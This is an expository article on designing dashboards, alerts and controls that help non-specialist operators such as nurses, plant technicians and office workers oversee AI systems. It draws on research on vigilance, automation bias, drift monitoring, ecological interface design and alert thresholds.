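# Designing AI interfaces for non-specialist operators: dashboards, alerts and simplified controls

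## Who supervises AI at work, and what do they need from the interface?

An operator is a person who uses or supervises an AI system at work. Many operators have no training in machine learning. Nurses, clinical officers, plant technicians, school staff and office workers are now responsible for systems whose models they cannot inspect. They work through an interface, which usually consists of a dashboard that shows the system's outputs and condition, alerts (called "alarms" in the process industries) that prompt the operator to look at something or act, and controls for changing, rejecting or stopping what the system does. These parts are meant to support human oversight, which is a person's ability to monitor an AI system, understand its output, and overrule or stop it.

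The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in many fields now regard this oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. There is little evidence to support that confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, describes earlier research as split between controlled experiments on mostly artificial checking tasks and high-level conceptual arguments, with little on how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

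"Success" also tends to refer to three different results: operators like an interface, they make better decisions with it, or fewer people come to harm. None of these guarantees the next. The intensive-care nurses in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* described AI support as potentially useful for alerts and reviewing information, but the study could not establish that AI improved their decisions or reduced missed care.

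### Knowing the job without knowing the model

Three invented but ordinary cases help to fix who these people are.

A nurse on a surgical ward sees a score beside each patient's name, a model's estimate of the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next few hours. When a score crosses a threshold, an alert opens on her screen. She knows that the man in bed six came back from theatre an hour ago and that his blood-pressure cuff keeps slipping, but she doesn't know which readings raised his score.

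A technician in a chemical plant's control room uses an AI system that recommends new target values for temperature and flow, which he accepts or ignores. He knows which valve sticks in cold weather, but not whether the system's training data included a winter like this one.

An office worker asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to match a month of invoices to payments. The agent opens files, changes entries and drafts emails to suppliers. The worker knows which supplier always bills twice by mistake, but she sees only the steps of the agent's work that the interface displays.

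Each of them knows the job, including the patient, plant or suppliers involved and what a plausible answer looks like. They lack knowledge of the model, such as the data behind it, the conditions in which it tends to fail, and how far its scores can be trusted. Teaching them machine learning would close only part of that gap. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses control rooms and cockpits, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable.

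That judgment draws on knowledge of the job, so a good interface has to turn facts about the model into facts the operator can use. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager can use a warning that an applicant's recording is bad without understanding the transcription module.

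Without that kind of help, people tend to redo the work themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They then asked for a clear account of their role, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a way to contribute meaningfully to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. The participants were psychologists and computer scientists sketching interfaces on paper, so the workshops are evidence of what overseers want, not of whether the sketched interfaces would help people catch more grading errors.

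*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a week-long research seminar, lists four things on which effective oversight depends: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and fitting intentions. An interface can help a good deal with knowledge and power, but it can do less about the self-control of a nurse at the end of a double shift or the intentions of a clerk whose manager rewards speed.

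### Notice, understand, decide, act

Overseeing a running system has four steps. The operator notices that something may be wrong, understands what it means, decides whether to go along with the AI, and acts. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same loop, calling the steps monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Dashboards, alerts and controls help in different ways at each step.

| Step | Dashboard | Alert | Control | How the step fails |
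|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Shows trends, gaps in the data and the time of the last update | Draws attention to a rare event | Lets the operator test that alerts work | The operator has stopped watching, or dismisses alerts unread |
| Understand | Puts the output beside the readings and their normal range | Names the problem, its place and its urgency | Opens the underlying record | The operator sees the number and misjudges what it means or where things are heading |
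| Decide | Shows evidence that the AI did not use | Gives the time left to choose | Records agreement or disagreement | The operator trusts the AI when it is wrong, or distrusts it when it is right |
| Act | Confirms what has changed | Reaches someone with authority | Overrides, pauses, stops or hands over | The operator lacks the permission, time or skill, or has no safe way to stop |

The longer people watch for rare signals, the fewer they detect, a decline that psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on airborne radar. His later experiments showed the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, the effect was robust after the first half hour, for both sights and sounds. A telephone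 call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A memo telling staff to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough to ensure oversight.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate find that watchers often do demand stronger evidence over time, and they warn that some apparent losses of sensitivity are statistical artifacts or reflect periods when the watcher has stopped looking. They also describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which suggests that people begin by overestimating how often signals will come and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Someone supervising an AI system that rarely makes mistakes would presumably adjust in the same way,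 though laboratory tasks differ greatly from work on a hospital ward.

Bainbridge concluded that people cannot keep watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm with a sound has to do it. She then asked who notices when the alarm system breaks. Alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after many that were false or unimportant. Because serious faults are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, reports that of the factors it measured, alert fatigue had the strongest association with a nurse's intention to override AI alerts, meaning to reject or replace the AI's output. The nurses reported their own intentions at a single point in time, so the link could run in the other direction. A nurse who already distrusts the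 system may find its alerts more tiring.

Operators need situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection into the near future. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates perception with an operator reading process temperatures on a control panel. Comprehension would be recognising a rising temperature as a sign of failing cooling, and projection would be expecting the reactor to pass its limit in ten minutes. A dashboard that shows only the current temperature supports perception, but the operator has to work out what the reading means and what is likely to follow.

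Operators need time to understand what a system is doing before they step in. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator pulled from other work by an alert doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Language models may also make problems hard to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the output warrants, though the studies it found did not test this directly. The same concern applies to the office worker reading an agent's tidy summary of the invoices.

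### Three ways to decide wrongly

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Discussions of automation bias easily leave out a third error, which is rejecting correct advice.

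Years of training in a job only partly protect people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic.

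It is harder to design against operators missing a fault that the AI did not flag, because the screen shows nothing for them to question. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed scheme for evaluating clinical AI, coins the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. Some of that trust is reasonable, because the absence of an alert is stronger evidence when the detector is more sensitive. It becomes misplaced when a nurse does not know how often the system misses cases, or that it misses more of them among patients like hers. So far the proposal is theoretical and includes no measurement of how often omission trust occurs.

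*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on middle-ear infections and computed one index for rejecting correct AI advice and another for accepting wrong advice. On the aversion index, a value above 1 means that participants kept their own wrong answers despite the AI support. Medical students scored 1.1, and clinicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.68. On the automation bias index, a value above 1 means that the AI misled participants, and the same two groups scored 1.4 and 0.9. The students did worse on both, which suggests that the problem is telling good advice from bad, and that making people trust the AI more or less would not solve it.

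The goal is usually called appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experiment that gives people only wrong advice cannot measure this, because someone who rejected all advice would get a perfect score. Some operators need to trust the AI more and others less. In the Timișoara survey, 26.8% of the nurses tended to over-trust the AI, 32.2% resisted it, and 41.0% were in between. A warning that makes the over-trusting nurses more cautious may give the resistant ones another reason to ignore the screen.

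### Bainbridge's irony and the need for practice

Operators must be able to act on their decisions. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether an intervention is possible in the time that remains without unacceptable losses. The hiring manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. An air traffic controller has fewer options because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

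Between those extremes somebody has to take over, and this leads to the irony in her title. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave him what they could not work out how to automate, which in practice means the rare and abnormal cases. Meanwhile, he has stopped doing the routine work that kept his skills alive. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After long enough at the monitor, the experienced operator may have become inexperienced, and he then takes over when something has already gone wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual.

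Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

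Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of process control and aviation and reports no experiment of its own, but it is still relevant. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in AI, where using the system may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite a 2025 multicentre observational study of the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. The argument probably applies more to some of the three operators than to others. The technician is almost exactly the person Bainbridge had in mind. The nurse still examines patients all day, though she may lose the habit of spotting deterioration unaided. The office worker usually has time to think, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. But if the agent matches every invoice for two years, she too will forget how the accounts fit together.

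Better interfaces can still worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call this kind of outcome an irony and apply the term to the discipline's own reliance on training, procedures and design. Bainbridge had already seen examples. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it, a concern that also applies to simplified screens.

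### The rest of the oversight arrangement

An operator cannot repair a model alone and cannot see many of its faults. For example, if a model's scores are slightly too low for one group of patients, each case can look like bad luck. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat oversight as the work of several people. Their framework, which grew out of the seminar that Langer and colleagues report, has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the oversight task, its personnel, any supporting technology and its own organisation. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also oversees it whenever she corrects its report.

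Oversight happens on at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and can lead to retraining or redesign, for example after drift. Drift is a change in the incoming data or in the world that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the hiring example, the manager gets warnings about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant. A technician watches a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether the problems others report amount to unfairness. The manager can disregard a score, while the technician and the compliance officer can stop the evaluation module. The nurse, the plant technician and the office worker therefore each need an interface that lets them reject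 an output and also report a suspicion to somebody who can look for a pattern.

Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a demanding standard that they have not yet shown their framework meets. Teams of co-authors filled in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which tests whether the framework helps people think through an oversight arrangement. The exercise did reveal a flaw in the hiring case, where each of the two designated overseers could assume that the other was responsible.

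## What should a dashboard show someone who cannot inspect the model?

Engineers who maintain an AI system usually watch a monitoring page that plots latency (how long the system takes to answer), error rates and drift statistics, which measure how far incoming data have moved from the model's training data. When one of these rises, an engineer can check the logs, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. A ward nurse can do none of this, so the same page would worry her without helping her act. She needs to know whether the system is running, which mode it is in, whether its inputs are valid, whether this patient falls within the range its developers tested, and what to do if something is wrong.

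The messages in this table are invented, but each starts from something engineers can measure or log.

| Engineer's measure | Operator's question | Message on the dashboard | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime and latency | Is it running? | "No new scores since 02:10" | Returns to scheduled checks by hand |
| Configuration log | Which mode is it in? | "Advice only: you set the flow" | Makes the next change herself |
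| Missing or faulty readings | Are the inputs valid? | "Bed 6: no blood pressure for 40 minutes" | Refits the cuff and ignores the score until it updates |
| Accuracy by patient group | Does this case lie within the tested range? | "Not tested on dialysis patients" | Assesses the patient without the score |

The time of the last update belongs beside the score, not on a separate status page, because a low score that stopped updating at 02:10 looks the same at 05:00 as one that has stayed low all night. The mode matters most when control is about to pass from the system to the operator. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on overseeing automated systems. One of them reports that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. If the display announces the change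 only when it happens, the operator may spend those 27 seconds in charge of a situation she doesn't yet understand.

One-page model labels, such as the "Model Facts" label in medicine, partly address whether a model has been tested on cases like the current one. The label lists what the model predicts, which patients its developers tested it on, how accurate it was and when staff should not use it. But the label is the same for every patient. If the developers left out dialysis patients, a nurse would have to remember that mid-shift and notice that her patient is on dialysis. Software can make that comparison and put a warning next to the patient's score.

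### Turning a drift statistic into an instruction

Suppose the plant technician's system recommends cooling-water flows, and a hard winter arrives. The engineers' page tracks the population stability index, a common drift statistic. To calculate it, software sorts an input's values into bands and compares the share of readings in each band now (p) with the share in the training data (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

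With invented figures for the temperature of the incoming water, the sum looks like this:

| Water temperature | Training data (q) | This week (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 °C | 5% | 40% | 0.73 |
| 8 to 14 °C | 25% | 40% | 0.07 |
| 14 to 20 °C | 45% | 15% | 0.33 |
| Above 20 °C | 25% | 5% | 0.32 |

The index comes to 1.45, and engineers often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. But the technician can't tell from this number which input has moved, whether the recommendations have got worse, or what he should do about it.

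Someone has to work that out in advance. An engineer sees that half the index comes from water colder than 8 °C and checks how well the system did in past cold-weather records. If there are too few records to trust, a process engineer decides what the technician should use instead of the recommendation. The resulting message is: "Cooling water is at 5 °C. Flow recommendations are unreliable below 8 °C. Use the winter flow table."

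The index has disappeared from the message, and it shouldn't trigger the message either. It describes a week of readings, whereas the technician has to decide about the water in the pipe now, which may be warm enough on a mild afternoon in the same cold week. (How often such a message should interrupt him is a matter of alert thresholds.)

Drift statistics on inputs also miss some faults. If scale builds up inside a heat exchanger, the same flow of water at the same temperature removes less heat, so the advice is wrong even though every input looks normal. An all-clear on the dashboard should therefore read "inputs normal" rather than "AI working correctly", because the statistics check only the inputs.

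### Ecological interface design: showing the process

Another approach is to show the operator the process being modeled instead of the model. In ecological interface design, a theory that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for complex plants, designers display the constraints of the process. They first describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws and functions that serve this purpose, down to individual pumps and valves. Then they list the relations that must hold between measurements while the plant is working normally. They draw each relation as a shape that visibly breaks when the relation no longer holds, and link the shape to the equipment so that the operator can trace the break to a cause.

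A methanol tank makes a good example. A pump draws methanol out, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space and hold the pressure. If the temperature is constant and one ignores methanol vapour, the gas law gives the rate at which the pressure changes:

rate of change of pressure = (pressure / gas volume) × (nitrogen in − methanol out)

Both flows are volumes per hour at tank conditions. If the tank holds 20 cubic metres of gas at 1 bar, methanol leaves at 5 cubic metres an hour and no nitrogen comes in, the pressure at first falls by 0.25 bar an hour, or 0.03 bar in about seven minutes.

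A conventional screen lists the pressure and the two flows as numbers, beside a light showing that the controller is in automatic. The light can stay on throughout a fault, because it shows only which mode someone selected, not whether the pressure is under control. An ecological display might draw the flows as two bars with a line joining their tops. A level line means the pressure is steady, and a steeper slope means it is changing faster.

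The theory is attractive because it should help with faults nobody foresaw. An alarm list covers only the failures its designers thought of, whereas the line tilts whether a valve is stuck or the nitrogen supply is empty. If the pressure falls while the line is level, the operator has reason to suspect a leak or a bad sensor. Operators can also use the line to check an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommended a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour for one such fault. A technician looking at the bars could judge whether that flow would level the line, even without knowing anything about the model.

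This carries over better to work with firm constraints. In bookkeeping, the opening balance plus new invoices minus payments must equal the closing balance, so a display could show the office worker a gap as soon as her agent's edits break the sum. It would not catch a payment matched to the wrong invoice for the same amount. On a hospital ward, no equally firm rule connects a patient's pulse to his temperature, so a nurse's display can show normal ranges and trends but seldom a clear contradiction.

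### Agent transparency: what, why and what next

When a constraint is too loose to draw, the operator depends more on information from the AI system. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of agent transparency, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the interface shows what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve. The second adds the system's reasons and the limits it is working within. The third adds what the system expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

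For the invoice agent, a first-level display might read "Matching 214 invoices to March payments; 12 entries changed". A second-level display would add that the agent is treating two bills of £480 as one because they carry the same order number. A third-level display would also show that accepting the changes will close the March accounts and email three suppliers, and that four matches are uncertain. The worker can then use her own knowledge of which supplier bills twice by mistake and which one really does send two orders under one number.

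The levels give the operator more to read. At three lines each, 214 invoices produce 642 lines, which nobody will read carefully, so it seems sensible to show reasons and forecasts only for uncertain matches and actions that are hard to undo. A reason can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. The operator is still relying on the system's own account, whereas an ecological display draws on separate measurements that can contradict it.

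Oversight also requires more than understanding. Saghafian and colleagues take a list of questions that a transparent system should let people ask from one of their twelve articles: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. The three levels help with most of these questions, but people need controls to correct errors.

### Alarms, procedures and AI advice in a simulated plant

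The CISC project, which studies AI support for safety-critical work, tested several kinds of display in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured the performance of 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. The baseline group had paper procedures and an alarm list in which every alarm looked alike. The second group also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured red, orange or yellow by priority. The third had the coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI panel.

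Every volunteer faced the same three faults. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed, and in the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and the volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating until 18 minutes had passed.

Colouring the alarms produced the only significant fall in the error rate, and only in the alarm flood, where an error meant letting the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the colours had no effect. The group with coloured alarms also kept the reactor stable for longer but was less accurate in setting the value the procedure prescribed. The paper makes about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance alone, so the finding on errors needs to be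 replicated.

Moving the procedures from paper to screen changed little. With on-screen procedures, volunteers finished adjusting the nitrogen valve sooner in the first fault. In the second, fewer performed poorly, but fewer also reached the top category. Error rates did not differ significantly.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested an AI panel that gave operators the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm, its likely consequences and a shortened procedure. In agent transparency terms, the panel covered the why and the what next, but it combined them with an instruction, so the experiment cannot show which part helped. The AI group reacted and recovered faster in both tank faults than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and it left the plant in a safer condition in the second. Amazu and colleagues found almost no difference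 between the groups in the alarm flood. The AI panel did not significantly lower the error rate in any of the three faults.

The AI group's speed may have come with weaker understanding. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 48 participants in the same simulator, with and without AI advice. The groups rated their own situation awareness about equally on a questionnaire after each fault, but the AI group scored lower when researchers questioned participants during the work. Differences in the questions may explain some of that gap. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists separate wording for the AI group, whom the researchers asked what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. A participant could answer those questions with only a vague idea of what was happening in the tank, or understand the tank and still be unable to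 answer them.

The effect on workload is also weaker than Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that AI support can reduce cognitive workload. The groups' overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly. Of its six components, only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with the AI panel.

Besides these measurements of performance and mental state, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* reports the volunteers' opinions of the displays. People without coloured alarms rated the display's help in telling alarm priorities apart at an average of 2.8 in the first fault, while people with colours rated it 4.4. In the alarm flood, the averages were 2.2 and 3.8. But the AI group did not rate its procedural support significantly higher than the group with on-screen procedures alone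 did, even though the AI group had worked faster in two of the three faults. The comparison is rough because the question was about the procedures, which some in the AI group had hardly used. Still, a team that relied on these ratings would have kept the coloured alarms and seen no reason to keep the AI panel.

The researchers' notes in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) help explain why the AI panel did not do more. Several participants did not immediately notice its suggestions, and others skipped crucial steps while using it. Some tried to follow both the AI advice and the on-screen procedure, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. One participant who meant to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. During the alarm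 flood, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the others.

### What a simple display leaves out

*Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements* (Azadi and García-Peñalvo, 2025) reviews 43 studies of medical interfaces and lists twelve elements that affect how well such systems work. They include simplification, which streamlines work and reduces complexity, and visibility, which supports decisions and helps prevent errors. The two conflict whenever designers have to take something off the screen.

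The CISC panel lists only the necessary actions, whereas a conventional procedure in that plant has the operator troubleshoot, act, and then check the result. In the tank faults this saved time, since the AI had already found the cause. In the alarm flood, the panel first advised the operator to take manual control of the cooling water and change its setting. This did not work because the manual control had also failed, and the panel then advised calling the supervisor. An operator who has only carried out instructions will not have done the troubleshooting that would help them understand why the first attempt failed.

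The alarm flood was harder for everyone, and the group with full on-screen procedures did not do significantly better in it, so we can't conclude that the short procedure caused the trouble. The results support only a narrower conclusion, that a shortened display sped up the work when the AI had a remedy the operator could carry out and brought no clear benefit otherwise.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators use AI advice only when there is too little time to follow the ordinary procedure. Some participants did this unprompted. But operators have to judge how much time they have when they don't yet understand the fault, so the dashboard would at least need to show an estimate of the time left. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also suggest a "What If" display, which would let operators see the likely consequences of a recommended action before taking it.

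A reasonable compromise is a short main screen with one current instruction, and a second layer with the readings and constraints operators need to tell whether that instruction is wrong. The instruction and the full procedure should use the same names and order of steps, because people who saw two versions in the simulator thought they conflicted. The CISC experiments did not compare a layered screen with a short one. Operators who never open the second layer on quiet days may not know how to use it in an emergency, so Bainbridge's advice about practice applies here too.

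### What overseers ask for

In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, two of the four groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject button for each student answer because they thought it would draw them back into marking everything themselves. All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers, for example to find unusual ones or students just below the pass mark. Some wanted to see the AI's certainty. One suggested design shows average certainty for each type of exercise, which might show where the AI is weak better than a separate figure for every answer would.

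Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model of what makes work satisfying, and arrived at twelve design considerations:

| Aspect of the work | What designers should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's own role; feedback on progress and results |
| Autonomy | Choice of when to check; choice of how to check |
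| Relationships | With other overseers; with the people affected; with the AI |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflict between roles |

Most lists of dashboard contents omit motivation, and a bored overseer will miss things on any screen. But the considerations can conflict, as Faas and colleagues acknowledge. A counter of unchecked answers gives feedback but may also push people back into checking every answer. Giving the AI a name and a face, as some participants wanted, could make the work friendlier but the overseer less critical. The whole list rests on stated preferences and theory, and it comes from a task without urgent decisions. A nurse with one deteriorating patient may well need the button that the graders discarded.

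### Letting software choose what to highlight

A dashboard could also keep everything on the screen and let software continually decide what the operator most needs to look at. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) tried this for a person supervising four delivery drones. Each drone has eight readings, such as battery level, speed and whether its rotors work, for a total of 32. A common rule would highlight every critical reading for five seconds, but this can distract the operator from new information by drawing her attention to something she already knows.

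Their system keeps an estimate of what the operator believes about each reading. The estimate is updated when a gaze model, which predicts where people look on a screen, has the simulated operator look at that reading. Otherwise it stays as it was and gradually becomes out of date. A learning algorithm then chooses highlights so as to keep a running penalty low:

penalty = Σ (importance × gap between actual and believed value) + 500 × number of highlights

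A rotor has an importance of 100 and counts as 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. Each time step in which the operator hasn't noticed a dead rotor therefore adds 100 to the penalty, while one highlight adds 500. A highlight shown for a single step lowers the total penalty only if it makes the operator notice the failure more than roughly five steps sooner. The distance to a drone's destination has an importance of 1, so the operator's error about it has to be large or last a long time before a highlight is worthwhile.

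In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous wind while its failed rotor was recovering. The system highlighted the rotor. The simulated operator looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor, and the system removed the highlight. It never highlighted the wind speed because the operator had already seen it. In other episodes, the system failed to highlight something when it probably should have. Klößner and colleagues report that its behaviour depends heavily on the gaze model and on the penalty for each highlight. If the gaze model predicts that people will ignore a highlight, the system learns not to show one.

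No real operator has used the system, so these results measure neither human performance nor stated preference. Klößner and colleagues describe them as preliminary and plan to test the system with people. That test would need to examine the assumption that an operator who has looked at a reading knows it. Bainbridge's plant operators wrote numbers in a log without noticing what they were, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. If it is wrong, the system would remove the highlight from a reading that the operator had seen but not taken in.

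## When should an alert fire, and how many can one person handle?

An interruptive alert blocks an operator's work until she responds, whereas a dashboard highlight can wait until she looks at the screen. The designer of an interruptive alert must therefore decide how likely a problem has to be to justify interrupting, for example, a nurse during another task. That depends on how often the alert will be right and how much a false alarm disrupts her work.

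### Why a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

Suppose the nurse's deterioration score covers 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. Engineers describe such a detector by its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert fires, and its specificity, the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the alert fires for 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients. It also fires for a tenth of the other 980, which makes 98 false alerts. Staff therefore see 114 alerts, of which 14% are true. That share is the alert's positive predictive value (PPV):

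PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all patients who will deteriorate, here 2%.

The hospital could make the alert fire only at a higher score. This would catch fewer deteriorating patients but disturb staff less often about stable ones:

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
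| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 16 | 13 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 29 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 31% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 7 |

Improving sensitivity alone would barely raise the PPV. Even if the looser setting caught all 20 deteriorating patients, its PPV would be only 17%, because the 980 stable patients would still trigger just as many false alerts. The base rate has a larger effect. In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same setting would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a PPV of 47%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a PPV measured in intensive care will hold on an ordinary ward.

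The false-positive rate, which is the share of patients who should get no alert but get one anyway, is also easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, recreated patients' records in a test version of a hospital's record system and ran three alerts on them. One alert, which offered teaching material about blood clots, had a false-positive rate of 11.1%, slightly worse than the 10% of the looser setting above. The published figures imply that only nine of the 50 patients should have had no alert, and that one of those nine got one. The other 41 qualified for the alert, so about 98% of the alerts were true. On the invented ward, almost nobody needs the alert, so a similar false-positive rate leaves only 14% of alerts true.

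### The probability that justifies an alert

Let p be the probability that a particular patient will deteriorate, B the benefit of a true alert and C the cost of a false one, both on the same scale. Raising the alert brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth raising when

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of reaching a deteriorating patient early is 19 times the harm of a needless interruption, the alert threshold is a 1/20, or 5%, risk of deterioration. At nine times the harm, the threshold rises to 10%.

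The rule applies to each patient's own probability, not to the overall PPV. The looser setting raises about 72 more alerts than the stricter one, and only three of these (4%) are true. With a threshold of 5%, the extra alerts as a group aren't worth having, even though the looser setting's overall PPV is 14%, well above the threshold. If B were 30 times C, the threshold would be about 3% and the hospital should choose the looser setting.

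B is the difference an alert makes compared with what the clinician would have done anyway, and it is harder to estimate than it looks. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including 15 clinicians who receive alerts. The clinicians felt that alerts for critical conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, should miss few cases even if that meant more false alerts, which is what the rule recommends when B is large. But they often named the sepsis alert as unhelpful, and one couldn't recall ever catching a new case because of it. When a doctor already suspects sepsis, a correct alert raises the PPV but brings almost no benefit.

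Alert fatigue raises C because each false alert not only takes seconds to dismiss but also makes the nurse less likely to act on the next true one. If staff act on 90% of true alerts under the stricter setting but, because of fatigue, on only 60% under the looser one, the stricter setting leads to help for about 12 patients and the looser one for about 10, even though the looser one detects more of them. If fatigue triples C in the first example, the threshold rises from 5% to about 14%.

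Some evidence suggests that people respond less as alerts multiply. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) summarises a study of British primary care in which higher alert volumes were associated with higher override rates. Fatigue could explain this, but a system with more alerts probably also has more pointless ones, which a well-rested doctor would reject too.

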